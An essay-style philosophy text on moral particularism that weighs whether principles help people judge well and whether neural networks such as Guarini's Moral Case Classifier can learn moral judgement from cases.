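The objection succeeds against Holton's principles as guides, and Holton more or less concedes this by giving principles so small a part in working out what to do. It is weaker against the other accounts. Every principle takes some judgement to apply, as Hart's rule about vehicles showed, but a principle can still guide us if it makes the remaining judgement easier. "Is this person entitled to rely on what I say?" is a narrower question than "What should I do?", and Tom may answer it well even when he would have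 answered the broader one badly. With Horty's defaults, most of the judgement goes into choosing and ranking them, which a person can do before having to act.

Generalists could also ask whether the skill of applying a generalization depends on principles that a person has grasped but cannot state. According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers outside this debate have argued at length about whether knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is true, but particularists and their critics have made surprisingly little use of the results. If all know-how consisted in knowing truths, Tom's ability to tell when the game has stopped would too. Some of these truths might be only about that evening with Maya, and a particularist could accept those.

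## Whether principles help people judge better

Even if no principle explains why acts are right, following a few might help people act better. A recovering gambler, for example, may do well never to enter a casino, even though not every visit would end badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that particularists about standards could consistently accept such guides, though its authors know of nobody who has. Particularists tend instead to agree with David McNaughton, whom the entry quotes as calling moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". Dancy's own encyclopedia entry calls them crutches at best, which a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

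Many principles leave a lot open but can still help a person see what to ask next, as Hart's rule about vehicles does. Suppose a judge believes that a criminal should get no more punishment than he deserves. If she also accepts that punishment should be proportional to the crime, she still doesn't know what sentence to pass, but she knows she has to work out which crimes are more serious.

### Inflexible people

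The more serious charge is that principles make people worse judges. In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy says everyone knows someone who won't make a plainly correct decision because he can't see how to reconcile it with an earlier one. Suppose a lecturer refused a student an extension last term because she had left her essay to the final night. This term, another student's father dies in the week the essay is due. The lecturer refuses again because he wants to be consistent. McNaughton calls this sort of inflexibility a "serious vice" and blames it partly on reliance on principles.

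Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, replies that details matter to generalists like Ross too. This is true of Ross's theory, but McNaughton and Dancy worry about how using principles affects people. A person can agree with Ross that details matter and still stop examining the situation once he finds a duty that seems to fit.

The lecturer's mistake doesn't show that people with principles make such mistakes more often than people without them, though. He went wrong by comparing the case with an earlier one, and particularists also expect people to learn from earlier cases. He compared them badly because he didn't consider why he had been right to refuse the first student. If he had put his reason into words, perhaps that students who waste their time shouldn't get more, he might have noticed that it didn't apply to the second student.

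### Special pleading

People often interpret their duties in ways that suit them. Philosophers call this special pleading when people do it without realising it and go beyond any reasonable allowance for their own interests. Tom, for example, dreads the conversation with Maya. By Thursday, he may think that she is too tired for bad news, that literary agents will tell her soon enough, and that his taste is unreliable anyway. Any of these considerations might matter, but he probably wouldn't have thought of them if someone else had to tell her.

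McKeever and Ridge think principles help here because a person can adopt them before his interests are at stake. If Tom decided years ago to give his friends an honest opinion whenever they asked, he didn't know then that it would lead to an unpleasant afternoon. Telling other people about the principle also helps. If Tom then made up an exception for the occasion, it would suggest to him and his friends that he isn't serious about morality. The encyclopedia entry compares this to New Year's resolutions and cites George Ainslie's evidence that public resolutions can help people stop smoking, even though a single cigarette makes almost no difference.

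Dancy replies that the remedy for poor moral judgement is better moral judgement, not a different kind. Anyone who might be distorting things in his own favour should "look again, as hard as one can" at the reasons in the case, and ask whether he really differs enough from other people to be exempt from a requirement that would bind them. Dancy admits that this can fail, but points out that an appeal to principle can fail too.

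Generalists find this advice unrealistic, because the wishes that distorted Tom's first look at the case are likely to distort his second, even if he looks harder. Comparing himself with other people is more promising. If Tom considers what he would think of another friend who kept quiet for the same reasons, he may notice how convenient those reasons are. This is close to the consistency that Hare demanded, and Tom needs no principle about honesty to make the comparison.

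A principle protects Tom best when he can easily tell that he has broken it. A smoker knows when she has smoked a cigarette, but Tom can tell himself that he gave Maya an "honest opinion" when he mentioned only her good dialogue. If his principle has an exception, such as being honest unless the truth would be cruel, he can persuade himself that the exception applies. Blunt principles therefore protect best against special pleading, but they are also the most likely to require the wrong thing in an unusual case.

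### Predictability and trust

Hooker argues that people also need to know what others will do. Suppose your neighbour Patty needs to harvest her crop now, and yours will be ready next month. Each of you will go bankrupt without the other's help, so she asks you to help her now and promises to help you later. You have never dealt with her, you can't ask anyone about her, and neither the law nor concern for her reputation would make her keep her word. You know only that she is a consistent particularist who is determined to act morally.

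Hooker thinks you would be taking a big risk. Patty believes that a promise may count for nothing in some circumstances, and that any fact might make the difference. Suppose Gerry, a generalist like Ross, offers you the same deal. He thinks that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promise was immoral or he was coerced or deceived into making it. He would break his promise to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam, even though that would predictably prevent more suffering. So with Gerry you mainly have to estimate how likely such an emergency is. If people would make the deal with Gerry but not with Patty, a society of particularists would miss many deals that would have benefited everyone.

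Hooker uses trust only to choose between views that are otherwise equally plausible, so he doesn't claim that the most predictable people have the correct morality. Someone who would never break a promise would be easier to trust than Gerry, but Hooker rejects that absolutism as implausible.

Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still behave in ways that others can predict. Patty, the particularist in Hooker's example, could believe that a promise might count for nothing and also that this almost never happens. Holism is a claim about what is possible, but to decide whether to rely on her, you need to know what she is likely to think next month. Hooker can correctly answer that you have no information about this. But then his example shows only that you learn little about a stranger's reliability from hearing that she is a particularist, not that particularists are unreliable.

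Hooker says that some of his best friends consider themselves particularists and are as dependable as anyone could reasonably want, but he suggests that they may be following principles without realising it. However, someone who judged each case well without using principles would also keep nearly all her promises, because nearly all of them would be worth keeping. If Hooker counts every dependable particularist as someone who unknowingly follows principles, their dependability could never be evidence against his argument.

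According to the encyclopedia entry, it is plausible that someone who rejects all moral rules is less predictable than someone who has absorbed some. But the entry also notes that generalists often answer the charge of inflexibility by hedging their principles and leaving room for judgement, and both changes seem likely to make a person harder to predict. Hooker himself says that people struggle to form stable expectations about justice and rights unless these notions are spelled out in concrete terms. For example, it is easier to know what to expect from a neighbour who never lies than from one who never exploits trust that the hearer is entitled to.

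### Holding people to account

If Maya learns that Tom lied about her novel, she may demand an explanation. Stephen Darwall argues that holding people accountable in this way, by making demands on one another and answering for what we have done, requires principles that people can state publicly. He also thinks that without accountability there may be moral reasons but no moral obligations. The encyclopedia entry suggests two readings of his argument. It could support principles as standards, though only for obligations. Or it could be a practical argument for trying to formulate shared principles, because people who stopped trying would lose a valuable form of respect for one another.

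Particularists can agree that accountability is valuable but deny that it requires principles. Maya can say that Tom knew she was about to resign, that she asked him because he doesn't flatter people, and that he told her he loved the book. Tom might answer that she had already handed in her notice. If so, her complaint is weaker. They have discussed the reasons in the case and what might have weakened them without mentioning a principle.

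Judging without principles works well between friends who agree about most of what matters. It works less well when a tribunal fines a stranger, who can fairly complain that he couldn't have known in advance what the tribunal would hold against him. Institutions may need public principles to provide this notice, even if the people who run them don't use principles to reach their decisions.

R. George Wright (2008), in *Dreams and Formulas*, discusses a judge like Solomon, who has to decide which of two women is a child's mother. One of them would rather give up her claim than see the child harmed, and this moves the judge to award her custody without consulting a rule. Afterwards, he could endorse the principle that, in close cases, custody should go to the only claimant who seems willing to make great sacrifices for the child. Wright thinks such a principle might help justify the decision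 to the public even if it moved no one. But if the judge published it, the next two claimants might both offer to give up the child.

### Formulas and experts

In *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making*, Zamzow (2015) uses research from outside ethics to answer the charge that principles make people rigid. This research suggests that people can learn to use rules with discernment, and that rules often do better than expert judgement.

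Much of this research compares two ways of making a prediction. Suppose a parole board has a prisoner's age, criminal record and interview notes, and wants to know whether he will reoffend. Its members can read the file and form an impression. Or a clerk can give each item a fixed number of points, add them up, and look up how often prisoners with that total have reoffended. Psychologists call the first method clinical prediction and the second mechanical prediction.

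*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones, made by formula. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and in most of the others the two methods did about equally well. The difference is modest, but it favours the formula even though experts can consider details that the formula leaves out.

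Later work has mostly been about when this result applies. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts a century of evidence for statistical methods, from parole studies in the 1920s to modern meta-analyses. But he points out that the prediction problems studied by Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose book started the modern debate, require a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* describes the comparisons as difficult to interpret. One body of research consistently favours statistical models over clinicians, but newer research has found that simple heuristics, which psychologists proposed as models of human judgement, can sometimes beat the statistical models. This finding gives particularists only limited support, because a simple heuristic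 is still a rule.

Experts seem to be good at collecting information but worse at combining it. This is awkward for Ross, who gave principles for identifying the relevant considerations but left weighing them to judgement. The research suggests almost the reverse, that someone like Joan should notice the passenger's discomfort and a formula should determine how much it counts. Particularists can welcome the part about noticing, but they think no formula could do the weighing.

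Much of this may not carry over to ethics. A parole board can eventually find out whether its prediction was right. But Maya may quit her job and write a bestseller, or run out of money by spring, and people could still disagree about whether Tom should have told her the truth. Researchers could score moral verdicts by how well they agree with a panel of good judges. But if those judges decide case by case, their judgement becomes the standard, and a formula could at best match it.

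Psychologists have also built formulas from an expert's own past judgements, and these often predict outcomes better than the expert does, perhaps because the formula is more consistent. A formula built from Tom's past verdicts could show him where he had departed from his usual pattern. But without an independent measure of success, it couldn't show whether he had been careless or had responded to something new in the case.

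Ethics also fits Recht's conditions poorly. There are countless things Tom could say to Maya, and no file records that she came to him because he doesn't flatter people. But some questions within a moral decision have measurable answers. A parole board needs to know how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and should probably use the formula to estimate this. If the answer is 30%, the board still has to decide whether that risk justifies keeping him in prison.

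The formulas in these studies also differ from most moral principles. "Keep your promises" has no fixed weight, and people have to judge what to do when it conflicts with something else. Meehl imagined a formula predicting that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. The broken leg resembles a disabler, and a sensible moral principle allows for disablers. But once people may override a formula, they can start to see exceptions everywhere, much as Tom did when he noticed how tired Maya was. So the evidence for mechanical prediction mainly supports formulas that nobody adjusts, while most generalists defend principles that people apply with judgement. Zamzow's point that people can learn to use rules discriminately is more relevant to such principles, though it too comes from outside ethics.

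### Teaching children

Hooker doubts that particularists can explain moral education. Parents say "lying is bad", not "lying is bad on this particular occasion", and he thinks children are grateful for general rules because they want to know which kinds of act will anger the bigger people around them. Telling them that what matters always depends on the circumstances would hardly help.

Ross thought people learn moral principles from particular cases, much as they learn arithmetic. We find that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually see that two and two must make four. Similarly, we see that it is prima facie right to keep one promise, and then another, and only later grasp the general principle. Hooker replies that even if this was true of the first people to make moral judgements, virtually everyone since has learned general principles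 first. He is right that children hear the words early, but a small child who hears "lying is bad" may not know that an honest mistake isn't a lie, or that a story about a dragon isn't one either. She has to learn this largely from cases, and until she does, she can't reliably follow the principle even if she can repeat it.

Particularists have said little about education. Dancy wrote that a successful moral education explains the good judge's ability, but that for the rest of us it is probably too late. Nate Jackson (2016), in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, finds this inadequate. He quotes a related complaint David Bakhurst made in 2005, that particularists were so preoccupied with disputes about the nature of reasons that it was hard to tell what would follow if their view were true. Bakhurst thinks a moral theory's success depends on how well it helps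 us understand people's moral lives. According to the encyclopedia entry, he wants particularists to emphasise how people develop into competent judges.

Jackson turns to the American philosopher John Dewey for such an account. Dewey reported an experienced educator's complaint that children left school with no sense of which facts were more important than others. On Jackson's reading, Dewey thought people acquire this sense through habits. For example, people who walk and people who use wheelchairs see different parts of a place as within easy reach, without applying a rule.

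Jackson thinks children form moral habits by doing things with other people. His daughter's church ran a project in which children, with help from adults, identified what families in need lacked, chose livestock that might help, and raised money to buy the animals. In projects like this, other people can accept or dispute a child's description of the situation, and she gradually learns to notice the same kinds of things in other situations.

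This is a plausible account of how a child could learn what matters without deducing it from a rule, but it doesn't show that she could do without rules. The adults presumably told the children not to keep any of the money. Jackson recognises that the traditions children grow up in often include rules. He answers that a tradition consists of a community's habits of noticing and organising things, so a child can learn from it without accepting any universal principle. But those habits can be bad ones, as at the school where the whole staff saw insolence in the same boys. A child who has learned a bad rule in words can question it later, but she may not realise that she has learned a bad habit of attention.

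According to the encyclopedia entry, Constantine Sandis thinks that "be kind" may hold without exception, but that it doesn't follow that one should always act kindly. Parents could therefore teach their children that kindness is always a virtue, and use particular cases to show them when a kind act would be a mistake.

Dancy could accept that children need rules until they can judge without them, but adults are often beginners too. Someone who judges well about her friends may have no idea what to do when she first has to dismiss an employee or care for a dying parent. She may need a rule from someone more experienced, and a particularist can let her use it as long as she doesn't assume that it must fit her case.

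## Whether a network could learn moral judgement from cases

Generalists such as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people can learn moral words from examples only if the examples resemble one another in a way that particularists can't accept. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replies that this doesn't follow. He suggests that artificial neural networks might help explain how people learn right from wrong without principles, because a network can learn to sort examples without anyone giving it a rule.

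### How a network sorts cases

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, and each connection multiplies the number passing along it by a weight. A unit adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result that depends on the total. Input units hold a description of the case, an output unit gives the verdict, and hidden units lie in between.

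A very small network can handle the earlier example of pleasure that counts +3 unless it is malicious, in which case it counts −3. The input p is 1 if the act involves pleasure and 0 otherwise, and the input m is 1 if it involves malice and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit adds the two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The output unit adds p, with a weight of +3, to the hidden unit's value, with a weight of −6. Pleasure alone gives 3, malice alone gives 0, and malicious pleasure gives 3 − 6 = −3. The network therefore reproduces the reversal that holists describe, although someone who looked only at the weight of +3 might think that pleasure always counts in favour of an act.

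A person could set these weights by hand, but a network that learns usually starts with random ones. A training program gives it a case, compares its output with the correct verdict, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this many times. The programmer has to supply the cases, the verdicts and the procedure for changing the weights, but doesn't have to supply a moral principle. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who has built networks to examine Dancy's suggestion, points out that the networks do use rules, such as the training procedure, but not moral rules.

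Networks therefore show that a learner can get from old examples to new ones without anyone stating a principle, but Dancy's critics never said that someone had to state one. If the cases follow a pattern, a network that learned to judge them well would presumably have learned that pattern too. So Dancy's suggestion is a stronger objection to the view that a learner has to grasp a formula than to the view that some formula describes what she has learned.

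### Churchland's prototypes

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thinks networks are a good model of how people acquire moral knowledge. In *Rules*, he imagines a classroom at lunchtime, where you see Johnny quietly taking a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. You see at once that this is theft. You also expect Michael to be upset and a row to follow unless someone steps in, so you tell Johnny off. On Churchland's account, your brain has matched the scene to a prototype, a pattern built up from earlier cases. That prototype comes with expectations about what will happen next and habits of response.

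Churchland thinks that the brain stores these prototypes in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. He illustrates this with a simple network that sorts faces into five emotions. Each of its 4,096 input units connects to 80 units in the next layer, which makes 327,680 connections. Learning has tuned these connections to respond to informative details, mostly around the mouth and eyebrows, and ignore the rest. If the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections stored prototypes at the same rate, it would have room for about 1.5 billion of them. Churchland regards this only as a theoretical upper limit.

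The theory also gives a plausible account of moral mistakes. Perhaps Michael stole the banana earlier and Johnny is taking it back. In that case you have matched the scene to the wrong prototype, and most of your expectations are wrong too. As you learn more, you may match the scene to a better prototype and suddenly see it differently. Churchland thinks that moral arguments often aim at this kind of change. People who disagree about abortion may begin by citing rules, but they soon argue about whether an early foetus is more like a cluster of cells or a defenceless person. McDowell similarly said that redescribing a case can be an appeal to reason.

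Churchland supports his view with evidence that good behaviour doesn't require consulting rules. Chimpanzees and wolves have orderly societies but no language in which to state a rule. His relative Aunt Betty lost the ability to use or understand language after a stroke, but still comforted crying children and shared pastries fairly. He also argues that a basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules couldn't find the relevant one in time to use it.

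These examples count against the idea that people act well by reciting rules to themselves. But people may still have absorbed rules they can't recite, as English speakers have absorbed an order for adjectives. Churchland says that rules in the literal sense require a language, so his conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Aunt Betty had spent decades talking about right and wrong before her stroke, so her case is good evidence about how people use moral knowledge but weaker evidence about how they get it.

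Generalists can also try to turn prototypes into principles. Tsu reports an argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith that anyone who believes in prototypes must accept that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the concept's central features. They argue that one can write this condition as a list joined by "or". Tsu objects that the most typical examples have all the central features together, and that such a list can't explain why some examples are more typical than others.

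Suppose that theft has five central features and that an act needs at least three of them to count as theft. There are ten ways of choosing three features from five, so an act is theft if it has all the features in at least one of ten groups of three. Tsu is right that joining these groups with a bare "or" loses information about how typical a theft is, but a generalist can restore it by counting the act's features. A theft with all five is more typical than one with three. If the features have unequal weights, or their importance depends on the rest of the case, the formula will be longer, and we can't learn from prototype theory how much longer.

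### Inference from cases to cases

Harman, who described the burning cat, found support for particularism in transduction, another idea from machine learning. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik uses the term for inference directly from known cases to particular new cases, without first drawing a general rule.

Suppose that all that matters is how many minutes you keep a friend waiting in the rain without sending a message. You know that 2 minutes is permissible and 10 isn't. One way to proceed is to draw the line halfway between them, at 6, and to judge every later case by that rule. Now suppose that six new cases come up, at 3, 4, 5, 6.5, 7 and 11 minutes. The rule implies that 6.5 and 7 are impermissible. With transduction, you look at where the new cases lie before deciding. In order, all eight cases are:

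2, 3, 4, 5, 6.5, 7, 10, 11

The widest gap is between 7 and 10. If permissible and impermissible cases each tend to cluster, the boundary probably falls in that gap. You therefore put 6.5 and 7 with the permissible cases.

Any line between 7 and 10 would give the same eight verdicts, so you can settle every case in front of you without having a view about 8 minutes. Particularists describe a good judge in much the same way. Harman argues that transduction can be reasonable because it can be more effective than generalising first. If so, a person can reasonably accept a particular moral judgement without already accepting an exceptionless principle, even tacitly. Harman considers it a difficult empirical question whether people reason this way.

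But the verdict on a case now depends on which other cases have come up. If 7 minutes had been the only new case, the cases would have been at 2, 7 and 10 minutes, with the widest gap between 2 and 7, and you would have classed 7 minutes as impermissible. Whether it is wrong to keep a friend waiting for 7 minutes surely can't depend on which other waits you are considering. The spread of cases may be evidence of where the boundary lies, but it can't make the wait wrong. Harman can accept this, because his argument is about what it is reasonable to believe. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't support particularism about standards.

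Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, points out that philosophers have long recognised inference from cases to cases. Bertrand Russell said that if we know that many people have died, we should infer directly from their deaths that Socrates is mortal, without going through "all men are mortal", because the general claim is less likely to be true than the claim about Socrates. Some psychologists think that people store concepts as collections of remembered examples. Thagard adds that researchers usually interpret a trained network's weights as encoding statistical patterns, not rules.

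Thagard accepts that using information about which new cases have come up is a new idea. However, he knew of no theory of concept learning on which people do this, and no experiment showing that they can. He also thinks generalisations help people explain things. If you have seen many drunk people, you may recognise that a staggering man is drunk by comparing him with them. To explain why he is staggering, it helps to know that heavy drinking impairs motor control. Similarly, someone might recognise a bad excuse by its likeness to other bad excuses but need a generalisation to say what is wrong with it.

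Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, doubt that Thagard's examples work without rules. In a feed-forward network, signals pass only from input towards output. Once its weights are fixed after training, such a network gives one output for each input. It therefore defines a function from features to verdicts, and they say this function specifies a rule. They make the same point about classifying a new case by finding the most similar remembered case.

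This is awkward for a particularist who wants to use both networks and transduction. A network with fixed weights gives the same verdict on the wait of 7 minutes whatever other cases come up, so it isn't an example of transduction in their sense. And if a rule of this kind is a moral principle, a network that learns to judge cases has learned a principle, even though nobody gave it one.

### The Moral Case Classifier

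Guarini trained a network called the Moral Case Classifier to judge short descriptions of killing and letting die. In every case, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also include any of six motives, such as self-defence or revenge, and any of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives.

The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Guarini enters a case one phrase at a time, coding each phrase as a set of numbers across the input units. After each phrase, the program copies the values of the hidden units to the context units, which feed them back to the hidden units when the next phrase arrives. This working memory lets the network combine the motive with what it has already received about the act. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

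Guarini trained networks in two ways. With straight training, the target output is zero until the network has received the whole case. With subcase training, the network also learns to classify the case as the phrases arrive. For example, it might have to classify a killing in self-defence as permissible, and then change that classification when the next phrase adds that many innocent people suffered. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks that couldn't learn their cases by straight training learned them this way. Guarini couldn't get the network to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

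He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He reports no overall accuracy for the test cases but describes the results for two kinds of case. Four training cases involved killing someone to be free of an imposed burden. The network learned to classify these as impermissible and gave the same verdict in all 33 test cases of this kind. Another four training cases involved letting someone die for the same reason. The network learned to classify these as permissible, and it did the same for all 33 test cases of that kind.

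So the network could extend a distinction from a few cases to many others, though every test case used the same short list of phrases. The results are evidence that it could handle new combinations of familiar features, but they don't show how it would have handled a new feature.

### How the network groups its cases

Guarini chose these two kinds of case because of an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compares this to pregnancy from rape, and suggests that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion is permissible in cases of rape too. Some people reject this conclusion at first because they think disconnecting yourself lets someone die whereas abortion kills, but they may find the cases similar enough to change their minds.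 Guarini wanted to understand how someone could see two cases as similar while giving them opposite verdicts.

Finding some similarity between two cases is easy. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini 2010) shows in a note that any two agents have infinitely many features in common, since neither is identical to one fish, to two fish, and so on. A useful account of similarity therefore has to specify which similarities matter.

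The Moral Case Classifier's hidden units represent each case as a pattern of 24 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini never told the network which cases were similar. The distances between the points developed as it learned the verdicts. He thinks this may help explain how children come to recognise moral similarities, since adults don't teach them in much detail what is similar to what.

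Nobody can picture 24 dimensions, so Guarini used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. He then drew all 326 cases as coloured cones, using their position, size, tilt and colours to show fourteen of these directions at once. Permissible and impermissible cases separated clearly along the most important direction. In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

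A case of killing to be free of an imposed burden lay on the impermissible side, which matched the network's verdict. But when Guarini also took the other directions into account, the case was closer to the permissible cases as a group. He measured this with Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how spread out a group is. Suppose, in one dimension, that permissible cases centre on 0 and typically lie 5 units from their centre, while impermissible cases centre on 8 and typically lie 1 unit from theirs. A case at 5 is 5 units from the permissible centre and only 3 from the impermissible one. However, it is 1 typical distance from the permissible centre and 3 from the impermissible one, so it would be an ordinary permissible case but a very unusual impermissible one.

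Guarini explains these results using pro tanto principles, which he calls contributory standards. Killing counts against an act, and freedom from an imposed burden counts in its favour. In the hidden units, the freedom outweighs the killing, so the case lies closer to the permissible ones. The connections from the hidden units to the output keep the same valences but change the weights, so the killing outweighs the freedom and the verdict is "impermissible".

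He tested the valences separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, though it had never trained on this as a case by itself. He then replaced the verb with a pattern of numbers that the network had never received, so that the case amounted to "Jill did something to Jack and freedom from an imposed burden resulted". The network classified this as permissible. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network's response to an unfamiliar input may be an accident of its training.

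A determined holist could say that killing to be free of a burden contributes only as a whole, with no separate contributions from its two parts. Guarini replies that it would then be hard to explain why this case lies closer to the permissible cases than killing for money or revenge does. If every case were an indivisible whole, no two cases would be more alike than any other two. A learner would have to memorise each verdict separately and would have no basis for judging a new case.

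This is a good objection, but Dancy doesn't hold such an extreme view. He allows for default reasons, partly to explain how people generalise. Guarini has a different argument against the idea that a reason like killing easily loses its force. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version, they can escape only by killing him, and in another only by wounding him gravely. In a third, they need only ask him to push a little harder. Even if all three acts are permissible, the killing is morally more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini thinks this is because the killing and the wounding both still count against acting, though saving many lives outweighs them. If saving lives had disabled the reason against killing, nothing would count against the killing, just as nothing counts against the request. This is persuasive about killing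 in this case, but holists need to show only that some reasons vary from case to case.

### What the verdicts built in

The network could learn only what was in the verdicts Guarini gave it. If killing always counts against an act in those verdicts, a network that learns them well will probably treat killing that way too. The small network for pleasure and malice shows that networks can also represent a feature whose valence reverses. One could compare the two possibilities by training similar networks on sets of verdicts with and without reversals. Guarini's experiment shows that learning from examples is compatible with pro tanto principles, so Dancy can't infer from the success of networks that principles play no part. But the experiment is little evidence that real moral reasons have a constant valence.

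Any attempt to learn ethics from examples requires choosing which verdicts to learn from. Harman and Kulkarni mention this problem when discussing juries. Applying learning theory to court verdicts would require cases labelled with the correct verdict, and they wonder whether experienced judges could supply the labels. A particularist could ask good moral judges to label the cases, but someone would first have to identify the good judges. A network trained on the verdicts of the teachers who saw insolence only in boys from one part of town would learn the same bias.

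Guarini also gave the network the features that matter, so it never had to identify them itself. He illustrates this limitation with two cases. In one, Jack rapes Jill, and in the other, Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no words for an act or motive, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. The Moral Case Classifier couldn't make this connection. Guarini suggests that another system could extract such features from a description and pass them to the network, which could then train on a few new cases that mention autonomy. He calls this suggestion sketchy and too simple. People who learn a new concept can suddenly see many old cases differently, whereas retraining a network on all its cases takes time. The Moral Case Classifier had only 57 units, and Guarini doesn't claim that it resembles a brain. Language models, by contrast, can take in ordinary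 descriptions without anyone choosing a list of phrases first.

### If moral judgement is uncodifiable

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons partly on the ground that moral judgement isn't codifiable. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. No list of rules can capture human moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
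3. So no machine can have human moral judgement.

McDowell's arguments support the first premise if "rules" means moral principles. But the second premise is true of a trained network only if "rules" includes instructions for multiplying numbers and adjusting weights. Those instructions contain nothing about promises or cruelty, and a programmer could use the same ones to train a network to recognise birds. The argument therefore uses "rules" in two senses. It may succeed against a machine whose programmers give it a list of moral principles to apply, but not against one that learns from cases.

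Someone could repair the argument by claiming that no finite procedure, even one without moral content, could reproduce moral judgement. This would cover trained networks, but is a much stronger claim than particularists usually make. Even McDowell accepts that there might be a physiological explanation of how people apply words, and a person's brain is also finite. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim has to explain why neurons can do what no other finite system can.

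Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on more than the idea that machines follow rules. They also think that moral judgement takes some further ability, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, and that robots can't have any such ability even in principle. The Moral Case Classifier does lack the ability to perceive facts in this way. Joan noticed the uncomfortable passenger for herself, but the network got its facts from Guarini, already sorted into motives and consequences. This is a serious limitation of that network, but it doesn't show that no machine could notice such things. If perceiving a moral consideration requires conscious experience, the argument depends on whether machines can be conscious, and the claim that morality is uncodifiable adds little to it.

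Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, complains that debates about whether machines could have capacities like human rationality are of little use to people who design machines. He instead asks how much computation ethical problems require. His opening example is a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but awful together, so you can't make the best salad by choosing the tastiest ingredients one at a time. You have to compare whole salads, and 30 ingredients allow more than a billion of them. Moral features raise the same problem if the importance of each depends on the others.

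Stenseke finds that most problems posed by the main ethical theories are intractable, meaning roughly that the time needed to solve them grows too fast as they get bigger. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Unlike the argument from uncodifiability, his analysis includes machines that learn. But no human judge is perfect either, and Stenseke suggests that limits on computation may also constrain human moral thinking. People settle for choices that are good enough, and his argument does not rule out a machine that judges as well as a good person does.

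### Whether trained weights are a principle

Some generalists might welcome a network that judged moral cases well. With its weights fixed, it would be a finite function from descriptions to verdicts. If every such function is a rule, as Harman and Kulkarni say, the network's success would seem to show that generalists were right. The Moral Case Classifier feeds its earlier values back in, unlike a simple feed-forward network, but it is still a function because it gives one output for each sequence of phrases, as long as it starts every case in the same state.

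This argument makes generalism too easy to prove. A list of a thousand cases with verdicts chosen by coin toss is also a finite function. A human brain in a fixed state may also give a definite response to each situation. If so, any reliable person would vindicate generalism, however she reached her verdicts, and generalists and particularists would have nothing left to disagree about. Such a function isn't automatically a principle, just as the universal claims that follow from supervenience aren't.

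A trained network gives verdicts on new cases, so it does more than list the ones it was trained on. If a network got new cases right across the whole of ethics, that would be strong evidence that moral verdicts follow a pattern regular enough for a finite learner to acquire, and against the view that there is no pattern at all. But success on a few hundred cases about Jack and Jill is evidence only about cases like those, and particularists can accept that some areas of morality are regular.

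It is also hard to tell from a network's weights how long the pattern is. If each context unit connects to every hidden unit, the Moral Case Classifier has 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24, or 792, connections. Listing their weights would take more numbers than listing the verdicts on all 326 cases. Yet Guarini can describe roughly how the network sorts the cases by listing a few features that count toward one verdict or the other. Sometimes a learning program even produces a principle people can use. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* mentions one by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that did this for a small area of biomedical ethics.

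Guarini calls a claim surveyable if a person can use it as a premise in practical reasoning. A principle that filled a thousand encyclopedia volumes would not be surveyable, and he suspects that even one volume would be too much. A computer could still use the thousand-volume principle. Guarini estimates that it would take up about 200 million lines of code, and points out that one version of the Debian operating system was longer than that. Whether a principle is surveyable also depends on the mind of whoever uses it. If people acquired brain implants that greatly improved their memory, a principle that is now unsurveyable might become surveyable without any change in morality.

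As with the very long rules for cruelty, a principle must be short enough to survey if it is to serve as a guide, but not if it is only to serve as a standard. Tom can't consult a thousand volumes before he answers Maya. He could type her situation into a reliable network and follow the rule "do what the network recommends", which is short enough to use. But he would then be relying on the network as he might rely on a wise friend. He wouldn't know which facts about Maya made honesty right, and he could explain his decision to her only by saying that the network recommended it.

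A different problem with treating trained weights as standards is that two networks that start from different random weights may end up giving the same verdicts with quite different weights, so neither set can simply be what makes an act wrong. The function they share might be a better candidate, but it could match every correct verdict without explaining any of them, like the adjusted exponent in Newton's law of gravitation. To show that the function is a standard, a generalist would have to find the features it responds to and argue that those features make acts wrong. Guarini attempts the first step for his network, but the second is moral philosophy, which inspecting the weights can't replace.

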